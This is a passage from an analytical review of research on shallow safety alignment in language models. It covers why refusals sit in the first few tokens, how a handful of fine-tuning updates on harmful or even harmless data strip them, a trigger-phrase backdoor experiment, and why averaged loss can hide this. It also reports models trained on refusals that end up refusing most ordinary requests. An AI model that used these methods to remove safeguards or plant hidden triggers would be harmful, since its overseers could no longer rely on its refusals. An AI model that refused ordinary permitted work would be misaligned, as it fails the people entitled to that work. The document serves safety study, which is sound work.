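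Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found a similar pattern in newer models. On HEx-PHI prompts, the KL divergence between an aligned Llama model and its base model started at about 1.8 and fell to about 0.5. They describe the models as Llama 3.1 8B, but a related analysis pairs a Llama-3.1 base model with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If the KL measurements used that mixed pair, some of the divergence may come from the version difference rather than safety training.

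A late value of 0.5 also adds up, because there are so many late tokens. If the first five tokens of a 100-token answer have a divergence of 1.8 each and the other 95 have 0.5 each, the opening contributes 9 of the total 56.5, or about 16%. Qi and colleagues write that most of the KL "budget" in safety training goes to the first few tokens, but on Bach and colleagues' figures, the opening has the highest divergence per token and probably not most of the total.

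Much of the remainder may have little to do with safety. Bach and colleagues found that the tokens the base model favoured more than the aligned one were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. The number of such tokens fell from 45 at early positions to 35 at later ones on harmful prompts, and from 30 to 25 on ordinary instructions. Some of the early concentration therefore appears even when there is nothing to refuse, perhaps because training also teaches a model how an assistant usually starts a reply.

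Comparing a model with itself can reduce this confusion. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave one copy of Qwen3-0.6B harmful requests with an instruction that encouraged refusal, and gave another copy only the requests. They then compared the two copies' predictions throughout the second copy's 500 responses.

The divergence spiked within the first 10 tokens and faded after the 30th. It was especially large at words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", but also at formatting marks and at "Title". Both copies have the same parameters, so differences in general training cannot explain the peak. However, the model is very small, and the experiment only shows where a safety instruction changes the predictions. Safety training may change them at different positions.

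### Why training stops at the opening, and when it doesn't

Qi and colleagues attribute the early concentration to how models are trained. People who write example refusals almost never begin with a harmful answer and then switch to refusing, so supervised fine-tuning contains few examples of stopping partway. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal rarely begins a harmful answer, so it is rarely penalized for continuing one. Lyu and colleagues add that the base model can already complete a refusal, so training has less to change after the opening.

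Different training produces a different divergence curve, as this explanation predicts. Qi and colleagues increased the divergence at later positions by training on responses that start harmfully and then refuse. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before answering, and reports that divergence from the base model stays high throughout responses to safety prompts but very low on general ones.

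*ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the conversation first and then write a token that records its decision. It finds that the divergence between versions with and without safety training spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision token and fades afterwards. Both versions also differ sharply from the base model at the first token, because they begin with an assessment while the base model starts to answer at once. That early divergence reflects a change of format, and the safety decision comes later. The decision can also come later in reasoning models, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* traces their refusals sentence by sentence through the reasoning.

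## If the average barely moves, why can fine-tuning change refusals so fast?

A few updates can stop a model from refusing, even though a reversed decision adds only about 0.01 nats to the average loss of a 300-token response. The loss value averages how improbable the reference tokens are, while an update depends on how quickly each token's loss would fall as the parameters change and on whether different tokens' gradients point in the same direction.

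### The gradient at a single token

Let $z_k$ be the logit of vocabulary token k, and let y be the reference token. The softmax formula gives the loss at one position as

$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Now differentiate with respect to $z_k$. The term $-z_y$ gives −1 if k is the reference token and 0 if it isn't. The logarithm of the sum gives $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is the probability $p_k$ that the model assigns to token k. So

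$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k}=p_k-\mathbf{1}[k=y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the reference token and 0 for all others. This is the formula quoted earlier from Li and colleagues.

Suppose a model usually refuses the padlock request, and the reference response complies. The model gives "Here" a probability of 0.05 and "I" nearly all the rest. The gradient is then −0.95 for the logit of "Here" and about +0.95 for the logit of "I". Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the logit of "Here" and lowers the logit of "I".

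The reference token's entry has size 1 − p, where p is its probability. The other entries also add up to 1 − p, so the length of the vector lies between 1 − p and 1.41 times that. This makes 1 − p a reasonable measure of how strongly one token pushes on the logits.

Averaging over the response shrinks every token's gradient by the same factor, and developers choose a learning rate to suit the overall scale. AdamW, a common optimizer, also divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so gradients that are all 300 times smaller produce almost the same update.

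### One decision token against 299 content tokens

A decision token with probability 0.05 has a gradient of size 0.95. How this compares with the combined gradient of the content tokens depends on their probabilities and on how their gradients add up. If 299 gradients of equal size point in unrelated directions, they are roughly at right angles to one another, so by Pythagoras' theorem their sum is about √299, or 17.3, times as long as one of them. If they all point the same way, the sum is 299 times as long. The table shows the comparison for two illustrative cases.

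| Probability of each content token | Gradient size of each | Combined, unrelated directions | Combined, same direction | Decision token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 15 | 0.95 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 9.5 | 164 | 0.95 |

When the content tokens are predictable and their gradient directions are unrelated, the single decision token contributes 55% of the gradient's squared length, more than the other 299 tokens combined, even though it makes up only 0.3% of the tokens and 16% of the total loss. When the content tokens have a probability of 0.45, its share of the squared length falls to 1%, which is still three times its share of the token count.

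The less predictable case is probably closer to ordinary prose. For a single response of this kind, most of the update would concern wording.

But training combines many responses. Suppose the decision tokens' gradients point the same way in every example, because each one raises the probability of complying, while the content gradients remain unrelated. Over N examples, the decision gradients add up to 0.95N and the content gradients to 9.5√N. Both totals reach 95 at about 100 examples. With 400 examples, the decision total is 380 and the content total is 190.

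### What the example depends on

The figure of 100 examples depends heavily on the assumption that content gradients are perpendicular to each other. Cosine similarity measures how far two directions agree, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical. If every pair of content gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.01, the total from the 29,900 content tokens in 100 examples would be about 1,650 instead of 95. Answers often share a format and a tone, so some agreement between their gradients seems likely.

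The decision can change quickly even if its gradient is a small part of the total, because the change depends on the part of the update that lies along the decision token's own gradient. Under plain gradient descent, content gradients perpendicular to that gradient change the wording but not the decision, however large they are. They slow the change in the decision only when the optimizer limits the size of the whole update, as AdamW approximately does. Content gradients could also speed up the reversal if learning to write instructions made an opening such as "Here" more likely.

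The example also uses gradients at the logits, whereas training changes parameters. The parameters may affect the logits more strongly at some positions than at others, and the calculation does not include this effect.

Some indirect evidence suggests that decision gradients agree across examples. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) cites a finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in a model's internal activations mediates refusal. If refusing requests for help with bomb-making and with fraud depends on the same direction, training the model to answer one request should weaken its refusal of the other.

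When a dataset contains both refusals and answers to similar requests, their decision gradients oppose each other, but the refusals may have little effect at first. Suppose the dataset has 90 refusals and 10 answers to requests that the model cannot tell apart, and the model starts with a 5% chance of complying. Each answer pushes towards compliance with a size of 0.95, while each refusal pushes back with only 0.05 because the model already predicts it well. The answers' pushes total 9.5 and the refusals' total 4.5, so the model becomes more compliant until its chance of complying reaches 10%, where the two totals are equal.

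A model can learn to refuse some requests and comply with others if it can distinguish them. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and another 100 paired with harmful answers, adding a trigger phrase to the requests in the second set. Afterwards, 90.9% of the model's responses to new harmful requests were harmful when the phrase was present, compared with 7.6% when it was absent.

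### Six updates on 100 harmful answers

A simpler experiment in the same paper provides the clearest measurements of how quickly refusals change. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful instructions paired with harmful answers, using AdamW, a learning rate of 0.00002 and 64 examples per update. They then tested the model on the 330 HEx-PHI instructions and counted a response as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the highest of five harm scores.

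| Updates | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

Six updates involve at most 384 examples, counting repeats. Training for 25 passes through the data brought the rate to 88.9%, so nearly all the damage came at the start.

The harmfulness rate can jump from 22.4% to 76.4% in two updates without either being especially large, because the softmax function turns steady changes in the logits into uneven changes in probability. If each update raised the log-odds of complying by 1, a probability of 5% would become 13%, 28%, 51%, 74%, 89% and then 96%. The harmfulness rate covers many prompts with different starting probabilities, so this is a rough analogy, but it explains why a model can seem barely affected after one update and mostly compliant a few updates later.

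To find where in the response the training had the most effect, Qi and colleagues measured three quantities at each token position: the loss on the 100 harmful answers, the size of the gradient from that loss, and the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original. They computed the divergence on the fine-tuned model's responses to the HEx-PHI instructions. All three were much higher at the first few tokens than later. The safety-trained model gave the openings of the harmful answers low probabilities, which produced large gradients there, and after a few updates its predictions had changed most at the same positions.

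This supports the central part of the calculation with gradients for actual parameters, not just logits, but leaves other parts untested. The curve averages the sizes of individual gradients, so it doesn't show whether gradients from different examples point in similar directions. It also doesn't add up the many smaller gradients at later positions, which together could exceed the opening's contribution.

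The three curves also don't show that the early gradients caused the loss of refusals, because every token's gradient acts on the same parameters. Interventions provide better evidence. In one, the same team restricted changes at the first five tokens, and the harmfulness rate stayed low.

If refusals are easy to remove because they depend mainly on the opening, a model that can also refuse later should be harder to change. In another intervention, Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat extra training on 256 harmful instructions before the harmful fine-tuning. In half the cases, the context included 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and the reference then switched abruptly to a refusal. After the same fine-tuning on 100 harmful answers, the model with extra training had a harmfulness rate of 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original. The result fits the prediction, although the extra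 training also gave the model more examples of refusing, which may account for some of the difference.

### Harmless data can have a similar effect

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when no example involves a decision to refuse. In an appendix, Qi and colleagues trained the same model on SQL Create Context, a dataset for writing database queries, and on Samsum, a dataset for summarizing conversations. After ten updates, the harmfulness rate had risen from 1.5% to 13.6% with the SQL data and to 22.1% with the summaries. After full training, which took more than 600 updates, the rates were 14.9% and 25.5%. The first ten updates accounted for 86% to 90% of the increase.

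Here too, the gradients were much larger at the first few tokens. The model had learned to open ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but answers in the datasets start immediately with the query or the summary, so their first token was improbable. Qi and colleagues suggest that correcting this difference in format also disturbed the model's predictions for refusal openings, which occupy the same positions.

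AdamW's first update moves most parameters by about the learning rate, almost regardless of the gradient's size. A large gradient at the opening therefore mainly affects the direction of that update. The problem they describe as excessively large gradient steps may instead come from taking full-sized steps in a direction that the change of format largely determines.

A test of learning-rate warmup fits this account. Warmup starts with a very small learning rate and raises it gradually, here over the first ten updates. The table gives harmfulness rates for standard fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The rates without warmup are averages over three runs, so they differ slightly from the figures above.

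| Fine-tuning data | Before training | Without warmup | With warmup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1.5% | 88.9% | 89.4% |
| Examples of an "absolutely obedient" assistant | 0% | 79.5% | 44.8% |
| Samsum | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.8% |
| SQL Create Context | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Warmup prevented most of the damage from the summaries and the SQL data without reducing the model's performance on those tasks, so the model could evidently learn both tasks without losing its refusals. Warmup did not change the final result with harmful answers, because training on them keeps pushing the model toward compliance until it complies.

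Harmless data has a much less consistent effect than harmful answers. Even without warmup, the mathematics data barely affected Llama-2. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT's rate rose from 1.8% to only 2.0% with the summaries and 2.8% with the SQL data, but to 81.6% with harmful answers. The researchers trained Gemma with a quarter of Llama-2's learning rate, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model or the learning rate made the difference.

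### Predictable continuations have small gradients

Theorists have offered several reasons why training acts mainly on the opening of a response. Lyu and colleagues study supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. They assume that after some position in the response, the base model gives every reference token a probability above 1 − ε, for some small ε.

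Their proof starts from the softmax function. When one token has nearly all the probability, small changes in the logits barely alter the distribution. Let C be an upper limit on how strongly the parameters affect the logits. The proof then implies that the loss gradient at each late token is smaller than

$$\frac{C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

When ε is 0.05, this bound is 0.33C. The formula for the gradient at the logits gives a tighter bound of √2 εC, or 0.07C, so the argument is stronger for a single token than the first bound suggests.

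The explanation is weaker for a whole response, because the limit on the combined late gradient grows with the number of late tokens. For 299 tokens, even the stricter version allows a total of 21C. If the decision token's gradient is 0.95C, each of 299 content tokens would need a probability above about 0.998 to guarantee that their gradients add up to less. The probabilities that Lyu and colleagues measured levelled off around 0.5, which is too low for the theorem to guarantee anything useful about those responses. Real gradients may cancel enough for the explanation to hold anyway, but we would need to measure them to find out.

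The proof also sets no minimum for the gradients at early tokens. If the base model already predicted the first words of a refusal, those gradients would be small too. Because the theorem only limits the gradients late in a response, we need separate evidence that the early ones are large, such as the gradient measurements on Llama-2.

Lyu and colleagues extend the result to many updates by showing that late tokens stay predictable as training proceeds. This extension applies to plain gradient descent and requires a smaller learning rate when there are more updates. That condition limits how far the parameters can move in total, which itself helps keep late predictions close to the base model's.

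DPO lowers the probability of the tokens in the rejected response, but the gradient for a token with probability 0.98 is only about 0.02, before DPO's own scaling. Once the context contains the start of a harmful answer, the model may therefore give the tokens that follow such high probabilities that training can hardly begin to lower them.

### No gradient after the harm is settled

Young reaches a similar conclusion for a different objective, based on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model generates its own responses, a function scores the harm of each complete response from 0 to 1, and training minimizes

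$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{base}})$$

Here λ sets the importance of avoiding harm, and the KL term keeps the trained model $P_\theta$ close to the base model. The proof tracks the expected harm $h_t$ of the finished response, given its first t tokens. Comparing $h_t$ before and after a token is the same comparison that defines a decision token, with harm in place of refusal.

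For the harm part of the objective, the gradient at position t is the average, over the preceding text, of

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)$$

The covariance measures whether the tokens that a parameter change makes more likely also lead to more harm. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero. Young defines the harm horizon as the position after which no token affects the harm score, and proves that tokens beyond it contribute nothing to the harm gradient.

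Suppose the next token is either "Here", which leads to an expected harm of 0.98, or "I", which leads to 0.02. If "Here" has probability p, the gradient of expected harm with respect to the difference between the two logits is p(1 − p) × 0.96. This is 0.24 when p is 0.5 but only 0.00096 when p is 0.001, because the model so rarely generates the harmful opening that training has little to penalize.

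Supervised fine-tuning produces a much larger gradient than reinforcement learning in the same situation. If the reference response begins with "Here", and the model gives that token a probability of 0.001, the token's gradient has a size of 0.999, about 1,000 times as large. This may help explain why harmful fine-tuning can undo safety training so quickly. The gradient from reinforcement learning shrinks as harmful openings become rarer, whereas the gradient from a dataset of harmful answers is largest where the model refuses most reliably.

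The two objectives also produce different gradients for surprising content. The word "shim" in the padlock instructions might have a probability of 0.02 and no effect on whether the response is harmful. Its gradient would have size 0.98 under supervised fine-tuning but zero under Young's harm objective. The theorem therefore cannot explain the curves from Llama-2's harmful fine-tuning, which used a supervised loss with no harm score.

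Young also applies the framework to DPO, which seems too broad. In the DPO formula that Lyu and colleagues give, every token in both responses contributes to the gradient, including tokens written long after the harm is clear. Those later tokens contribute little only because they are predictable.

Even for RLHF, a gradient is exactly zero only if the opening completely determines the harm score. A response can start with "Here is the usual method" and then describe a method that doesn't work. In the forced-opening experiments, about one in seven base-model responses that began "I apologize" was still harmful. For such cases, Young shows that a position's gradient is limited by how much its token changes the expected harm, so tokens with little effect have small gradients.

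Young's analysis is entirely theoretical and treats the prompt and the harm function as fixed. It allows for shared parameters, so training on the opening of an answer can also change later predictions. If that happens, Young predicts that a safety-trained model will differ from its base model late in a harmful answer but be no more likely to switch to refusing. Bach and colleagues report a late KL divergence of about 0.5, which is compatible with the predicted difference. Testing the prediction about refusals would require comparing how often the two models switch to refusing after the same harmful text.

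### Does the training signal decay?

Bach and colleagues argue that autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, weakens gradients at later positions. They call this signal decay. They analyze the ordinary loss, the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the reference tokens, and extend the conclusion to RLHF and DPO. Unlike the other two accounts, their explanation doesn't rely on later tokens being predictable or irrelevant to harm.

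The loss at every position has a direct route to the parameters through the same number of layers. Because attention layers combine information from different positions, a longer context adds routes through earlier positions, but it doesn't lengthen the direct one. It may reduce the influence of each earlier token, but the combined gradient need not shrink. So the premise that later tokens' gradients are diluted because those tokens depend on a longer context doesn't necessarily hold.

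Context length also grows too slowly to explain a sharp drop in the gradient after the response's opening. If a prompt has 500 tokens, the model predicts the first response token from 500 tokens of context and the sixth from 505. That 1% increase seems unlikely to cause a large drop.

The other premise is that parameters affecting early positions receive gradients from many loss terms, because early tokens influence all later predictions. Early tokens do have this influence, but a transformer mostly uses the same parameters at every position, so there is no separate set for the opening that could collect the extra gradients.

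The premise and the conclusion also concern different quantities. Bach and colleagues define gradient magnitude at position t using only the loss at that position, which excludes any contribution from later losses. If anything, the extra connections give a late token's loss more routes to the parameters than an early token's loss. The two premises therefore don't imply decay, though it could still occur for other reasons.

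As evidence, Bach and colleagues present the KL divergence by position and the number of tokens that the base model favours over the aligned one. Both measure the result of training, and the other explanations also predict a similar decline. The gradient sizes measured on Llama-2 are more relevant, but the early tokens also had higher losses, so the formula 1 − p accounts for at least part of the difference without any decay.

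The extra training on abrupt refusals gives another reason for doubt. When Qi and colleagues forced Llama-2-7B-Chat to start with 40 tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful responses 57.0% of the time before this training and 4.5% afterwards. Training could evidently change the model's behaviour deep into a response once the data included improbable reference tokens there. However, the refusal was still the first part of each example to count towards the loss, so a cleaner test would compare gradients for equally probable reference tokens at different positions in the response. If the signal decays, the gradients should be smaller at later positions.

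## Have loss and refusal behaviour been seen to come apart, and is averaging the cause?

So far, the claim that a model can stop refusing without its loss curve showing it rests mostly on arithmetic. To test this on real models, we need experiments that report both the loss and the safety behaviour of the same checkpoints. We also need to know which prompts the loss covers, because a loss computed only on cooking questions wouldn't show the change however we averaged it.

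### Training loss and refusals in the same runs

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, show that harmless data can weaken refusals if it trains a model to answer requests it would have refused. They reworded 1,000 ordinary instructions that had harmless answers to make the model more likely to refuse. For example, a question about viruses and worms became a question about "two malicious computer programs". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 34.2% of the reworded instructions before fine-tuning and 1.9% after fine-tuning on the original answers.

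If learning to answer causes the damage, pairing the same instructions with refusals should leave the model safe. Wang and colleagues tested this with two control runs. In one, every reference response was "I can't fulfill that request." The other used the model's own refusals for 277 instructions and the fixed sentence for the remaining 723, giving 154 distinct responses in total. Each run started from the same model and lasted 300 updates.

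The table gives the results on 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark and 200 ordinary instructions held out from training. A phrase search identified the refusals, and an AI judge scored harm from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help).

| Reference responses | Training loss | Harmful requests not refused | Mean harm score | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1% | 1.01 | 3.0% |
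| Original answers | 1.155 | 94% | 2.82 | 3.5% |
| One fixed refusal | 0.019 | 0% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 154 different refusals | 0.125 | 0% | 1.00 | 66.5% |

The original model refuses almost every harmful request and few ordinary ones. After training on the original answers, it refuses hardly any harmful requests, although a mean score of 2.82 suggests that many of its responses give limited help. We couldn't infer this change from the loss of 1.155 alone. But the table doesn't include the loss at the start of that run, so we can't tell how much it changed as refusals fell.

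The model trained on one fixed refusal had the lowest loss but was useless, because it answered all 720 test prompts with that refusal, word for word. The model trained on 154 different refusals still refused two-thirds of the ordinary instructions. It answered 60.5% of all the ordinary instructions with the fixed sentence.

The losses come from different reference responses, and one sentence repeated 1,000 times is much easier to predict than 1,000 different answers, so these results don't show that a lower loss makes a model refuse more. The runs differ both in how varied their references are and in whether those references refuse, and Wang and colleagues call the control unresolved. A model that refuses everything also gets a perfect safety score regardless of why it refuses.

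### A held-out loss that stays flat

A better comparison keeps the held-out text the same. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sets of 100 examples that mixed an ordinary task with some harmful answers. In the runs below, they kept the first 18 of the model's 32 layers fixed to test whether this protected refusals. They measured the loss on held-out task responses and the share of harmful requests the model refused. Each range covers three runs.

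| Harmful share of the training data | Held-out loss (nats) | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.942 | 92–96% |
| 5% | 1.524–1.562 | 74–92% |
| 15% | 1.535–1.540 | 8–14% |
| 35% | 1.534–1.552 | 0–4% |

A developer who saw only the held-out loss could not distinguish these models, even though their refusal rates differ greatly. The loss ranges for the second and third mixtures lie entirely within the range for the first, while the refusal rate falls from at least 74% to at most 4%.

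Choosing the model with the lowest loss would have been worse than choosing at random. With 5% harmful data, training all the layers gave a loss of 1.441 to 1.532 and a refusal rate of 0% to 10%. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network gave the lowest losses, 1.350 to 1.369, and a refusal rate of 2% to 6%.

Training loss can also differ between models that refuse about equally often. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues trained the same model on 100 harmful answers and no ordinary examples. The final training loss was 0.13 to 0.17 when they updated all the layers and 0.39 to 0.42 when they froze the upper ones. Both versions refused at most 1% of harmful requests. A gap of 0.25 nats per token adds up to 25 nats over a 100-token response, far more than we would expect from a few decision tokens that both models had learned, so the gap probably comes from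 how well each model learned the content of the answers.

### Studies that track harm without the loss

Models fine-tuned in the same way can differ noticeably in safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, and tested every checkpoint on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, after four passes through the Dolly dataset, one Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests and another 82%.

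Some of that gap is noise from sampling at temperature 0.7. With one response to each of 440 requests, the highest and lowest of five identical models could differ by up to about 5 percentage points on average. The 9-point gap is also the largest that Fraser and colleagues found among many comparisons. More importantly, they don't report the five models' losses. If the losses were nearly the same, the gap would be a good example of a difference in safety that loss doesn't reflect, but if the 82% model also had an unusual loss, it would be an example of loss reflecting the difference.

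In another of their experiments, harmfulness rose much less when they trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions instead of human-written ones. A model usually predicts its own answers well, so the training loss probably started lower, and here too the runs might have been easy to tell apart by their loss curves.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, followed four small Llama and Qwen models through five passes over each of five datasets. On the four datasets with checkable answers, task accuracy rose throughout training for nearly all the models. The harmfulness rate generally rose in the first or second pass and then fell, ending close to where it had started for the two 8-billion-parameter models.

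*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a different pattern, in which accuracy and harmfulness both keep rising with more training. Together, the two studies show that safety can either improve or worsen as accuracy rises.

However, validation loss can rise while accuracy improves, for example if a model becomes more confident in the answers it still gets wrong. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't report losses, so we can't tell from their results whether the loss curve changed direction when harmfulness did.

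### Dilution and absence

Validation loss can stay flat when a model stops refusing prompts it used to refuse, for two reasons. One is dilution, where the validation set contains prompts on which the model's decision has changed, and the loss at those decision tokens has changed too, but averaging over all tokens hides the change. The other is absence, where the set contains no prompts that call for a refusal, so no token's loss measures whether the model still refuses.

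Giving the decision token more weight can correct the dilution caused by averaging. In the earlier example of a 300-token refusal, the decision token's loss rose by 2.94 nats, but the average rose by only 0.0098. If we multiply the decision token's loss by 100, leave the others alone and divide by the total weight of 399, the average rises by 0.74 nats. The per-token losses therefore contain the information, but we would have to know which token to weight.

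With absence, there is nothing to weight. If a validation set contains only recipes and summaries, giving more weight to their openings shows how readily the model starts a recipe or a summary. The remedy is to add requests that the model should refuse. (Weighting the tokens of harmless training data might still affect refusals through the gradients, but it would not make the validation loss informative about them.)

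In the second row of Wang and colleagues' table, training on the original answers raised the share of harmful requests the model didn't refuse from 1% to 94%, but the share of ordinary requests it refused barely changed, from 3.0% to 3.5%. A developer who ignored the loss and counted refusals on the ordinary requests would have noticed almost nothing, and no weighting of the tokens in those responses could have revealed the change any better.

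Fine-tuning on a set that contains some prompts the model used to refuse doesn't always stop it from refusing harmful requests. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues added four alarming keywords to harmless instructions and again trained the model to answer them. The original model refused 94% of the instructions when the keywords came in a block at the end and 91% when they were scattered through the text. After training, the model failed to refuse 5% of the AdvBench requests if it had been trained on the block version and 69% if it had been trained on the scattered version.

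Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to ignore keywords when they appeared in a predictable place, but had to change its refusals more generally when they could appear anywhere. If both models learned to answer their training prompts, the loss at those prompts' decision tokens would have fallen for both, although only one model became much less safe. They ran each version only once, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

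Wang and colleagues' training loss includes relevant refuse-or-comply decisions for the reworded instructions, because the model had refused about a third of those prompts and the reference responses answer them. Dilution is therefore possible there, but we can't measure it without a starting loss or losses for individual tokens. The training loss doesn't include decisions on the AdvBench requests because those requests were not in the training data.

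The two runs trained on refusals have the opposite gap in their data, which contains no examples of answering. The training loss could therefore fall to zero even though the model now refused ordinary requests.

Lee and colleagues' held-out loss probably also stayed flat because the held-out responses contained few refusals. The ordinary examples in their training data came from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. If so, their result is strong evidence that held-out loss can miss a collapse in refusals, but it is not evidence about averaging. In their experiment on harmful answers, every reference response complies with a harmful request, so the loss does include the relevant decisions. The 0.25-nat gap there is consistent with content tokens dominating the average, but only the losses of individual tokens could confirm this.

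Fraser and colleagues used versions of their datasets that omit safety-related questions. A validation set drawn from the same data would omit them too. If the loss on that set failed to distinguish their five models, the missing questions would be enough to explain it.

In ARC, a set of school science questions used by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, the reference response is a single letter, so averaging can hardly dilute the loss. But the loss on that letter can't measure refusals. After Qwen3-8B trained on ARC, the checkpoint with the highest accuracy had a harmfulness rate of 35.8%, up from 6.8%.

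That rise is also misleading because models trained on ARC often answered safety questions with a single letter too, and the automatic judge labelled many of these meaningless responses unsafe. We should check that the behaviour really changed before concluding that the loss failed to register a change.

### A test that would isolate averaging

To find out whether averaging itself hides a reversal, we would need to measure the pooled loss, the loss at the decision tokens and the sampled refusal rate for the same checkpoints on the same prompts.

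The prompts could be 100 harmful requests, with long refusals as reference responses, and 900 ordinary requests with their answers. The original model should write the refusals, so that a high loss doesn't merely reflect unfamiliar wording. Researchers would locate the decision tokens before fine-tuning, by sampling completions from the original model. If they chose the tokens afterwards, they might pick ones that happened to match the refusal rate.

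They would then fine-tune the model and save a checkpoint after each of the first few updates, because six updates removed most refusals in Qi and colleagues' experiment. They would measure the refusal rate by sampling repeatedly at temperature 1, because greedy decoding might show no change until the refusing token was no longer the most probable.

Counting refusals separately from harmful responses also matters, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues sometimes found that Llama-3.2-1B's harmfulness rate fell between the first and fifth passes even though the model complied with more requests.

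If the decision-token loss follows the refusal rate and the pooled loss doesn't, averaging is the cause, since both losses come from the same set of token losses. If neither follows it, the model may be refusing in different words or deciding later in the response. Measuring the refusal-opening probability would help distinguish these two explanations. If both follow it, averaging dilutes the decision-token loss too little to matter for that validation set.

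Varying the length of the references would make the test stricter. The researchers could score only the first 10 tokens of each refusal, then the first 50, then all 300. Shortening a reference doesn't change the loss on its earlier tokens or the model's own responses, so if the pooled loss followed the refusal rate with short references but not with long ones, the added tokens would have to be the cause. The researchers could also recompute the loss for the same checkpoints without the 100 refusals, to show the effect of leaving refusals out of the set.

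None of the studies discussed here carries out this test. They show that loss and refusal behaviour do not always change together, but not that averaging has caused this in a real fine-tuning run.

The closest evidence is a comparison Wang and colleagues made before any fine-tuning. They wrote four versions of 100 harmless instructions, with each version more likely than the last to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse. For each version, they measured how often the model refused and its average loss over the seven tokens of "I can't fulfill that request."

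| Version | Average loss on the fixed refusal (nats) | Instructions refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.89 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 49% |
| 4 | 0.26 | 88% |

With such a short reference, the averaged loss follows the refusal rate closely. It differs by 0.93 nats per token between the first and last versions, or about 6.5 nats in total. If the refusal continued to 300 tokens and the added tokens were equally predictable in every version, the same 6.5 nats would change the average by only 0.02.

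Another of their measurements supports the assumption that the loss on the rest of the sentence would hardly change. For 658 reworded instructions that the model still didn't refuse, they compared the loss on the same sentence with its loss under the original wording. The total loss on "I can't" fell from 22.3 to 5.9 nats, while the total for the other four tokens rose slightly, from 2.2 to 2.5. The whole improvement therefore came from the opening, as we would expect with teacher forcing.

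Even so, the model refused none of these 658 instructions. A loss of 5.9 nats corresponds to a probability of about 0.3%, so "I can't" was still very unlikely, though much more probable than before. The average loss over the seven tokens fell by 2.3 nats with no visible change in behaviour. That drop is more than twice the difference in average loss between the versions that the model refused 6% and 88% of the time.

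## Does the argument hold for hedging, false premises and reasoning models?

When a refusal begins "I can't", we know roughly where to look for the decision. There may be no identifiable decision point in an answer that hedges throughout or accepts a false claim without comment. Even so, changing the model's behaviour takes a minimum number of nats, wherever the model makes the decision.

Suppose the original model wrote the reference responses, sampling at temperature 1, and we keep only the refusals. Let R stand for "the response refuses". For each reference y, fine-tuning raises the total loss by

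$$\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(y)}{p_{\text{new}}(y)}=\log\frac{P_{\text{old}}(R)}{P_{\text{new}}(R)}+\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(y\mid R)}{p_{\text{new}}(y\mid R)}$$

The last term, averaged over many such references, is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. If the refusal rate falls from 95% to 5%, the total loss therefore rises by at least 2.94 nats on average, the same figure as for a single decision token. R could equally stand for hedging or correcting the user.

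### Caveats and hedges

A model might start an answer with the caveat "Only do this to a lock you own" and then explain the padlock method in full. Because the caveat has a definite position, fine-tuning could remove it by changing its first token, and the averaged loss would hide the change just as it hides a reversed refusal. But if the instructions are the same with or without the caveat, removing it changes how the model presents its answer more than whether it complies.

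The only evidence on hedging here is informal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* scores responses from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, a rubric for judging how far a model complied with a harmful request. A refusal gets 0, and any other response gets the average of its ratings for specificity and persuasiveness. Responses that scored about 0.50 tended to start with disclaimers and give limited useful content. But the judge is instructed to ignore disclaimers except in creative writing, so a vague answer without one could also score 0.50.

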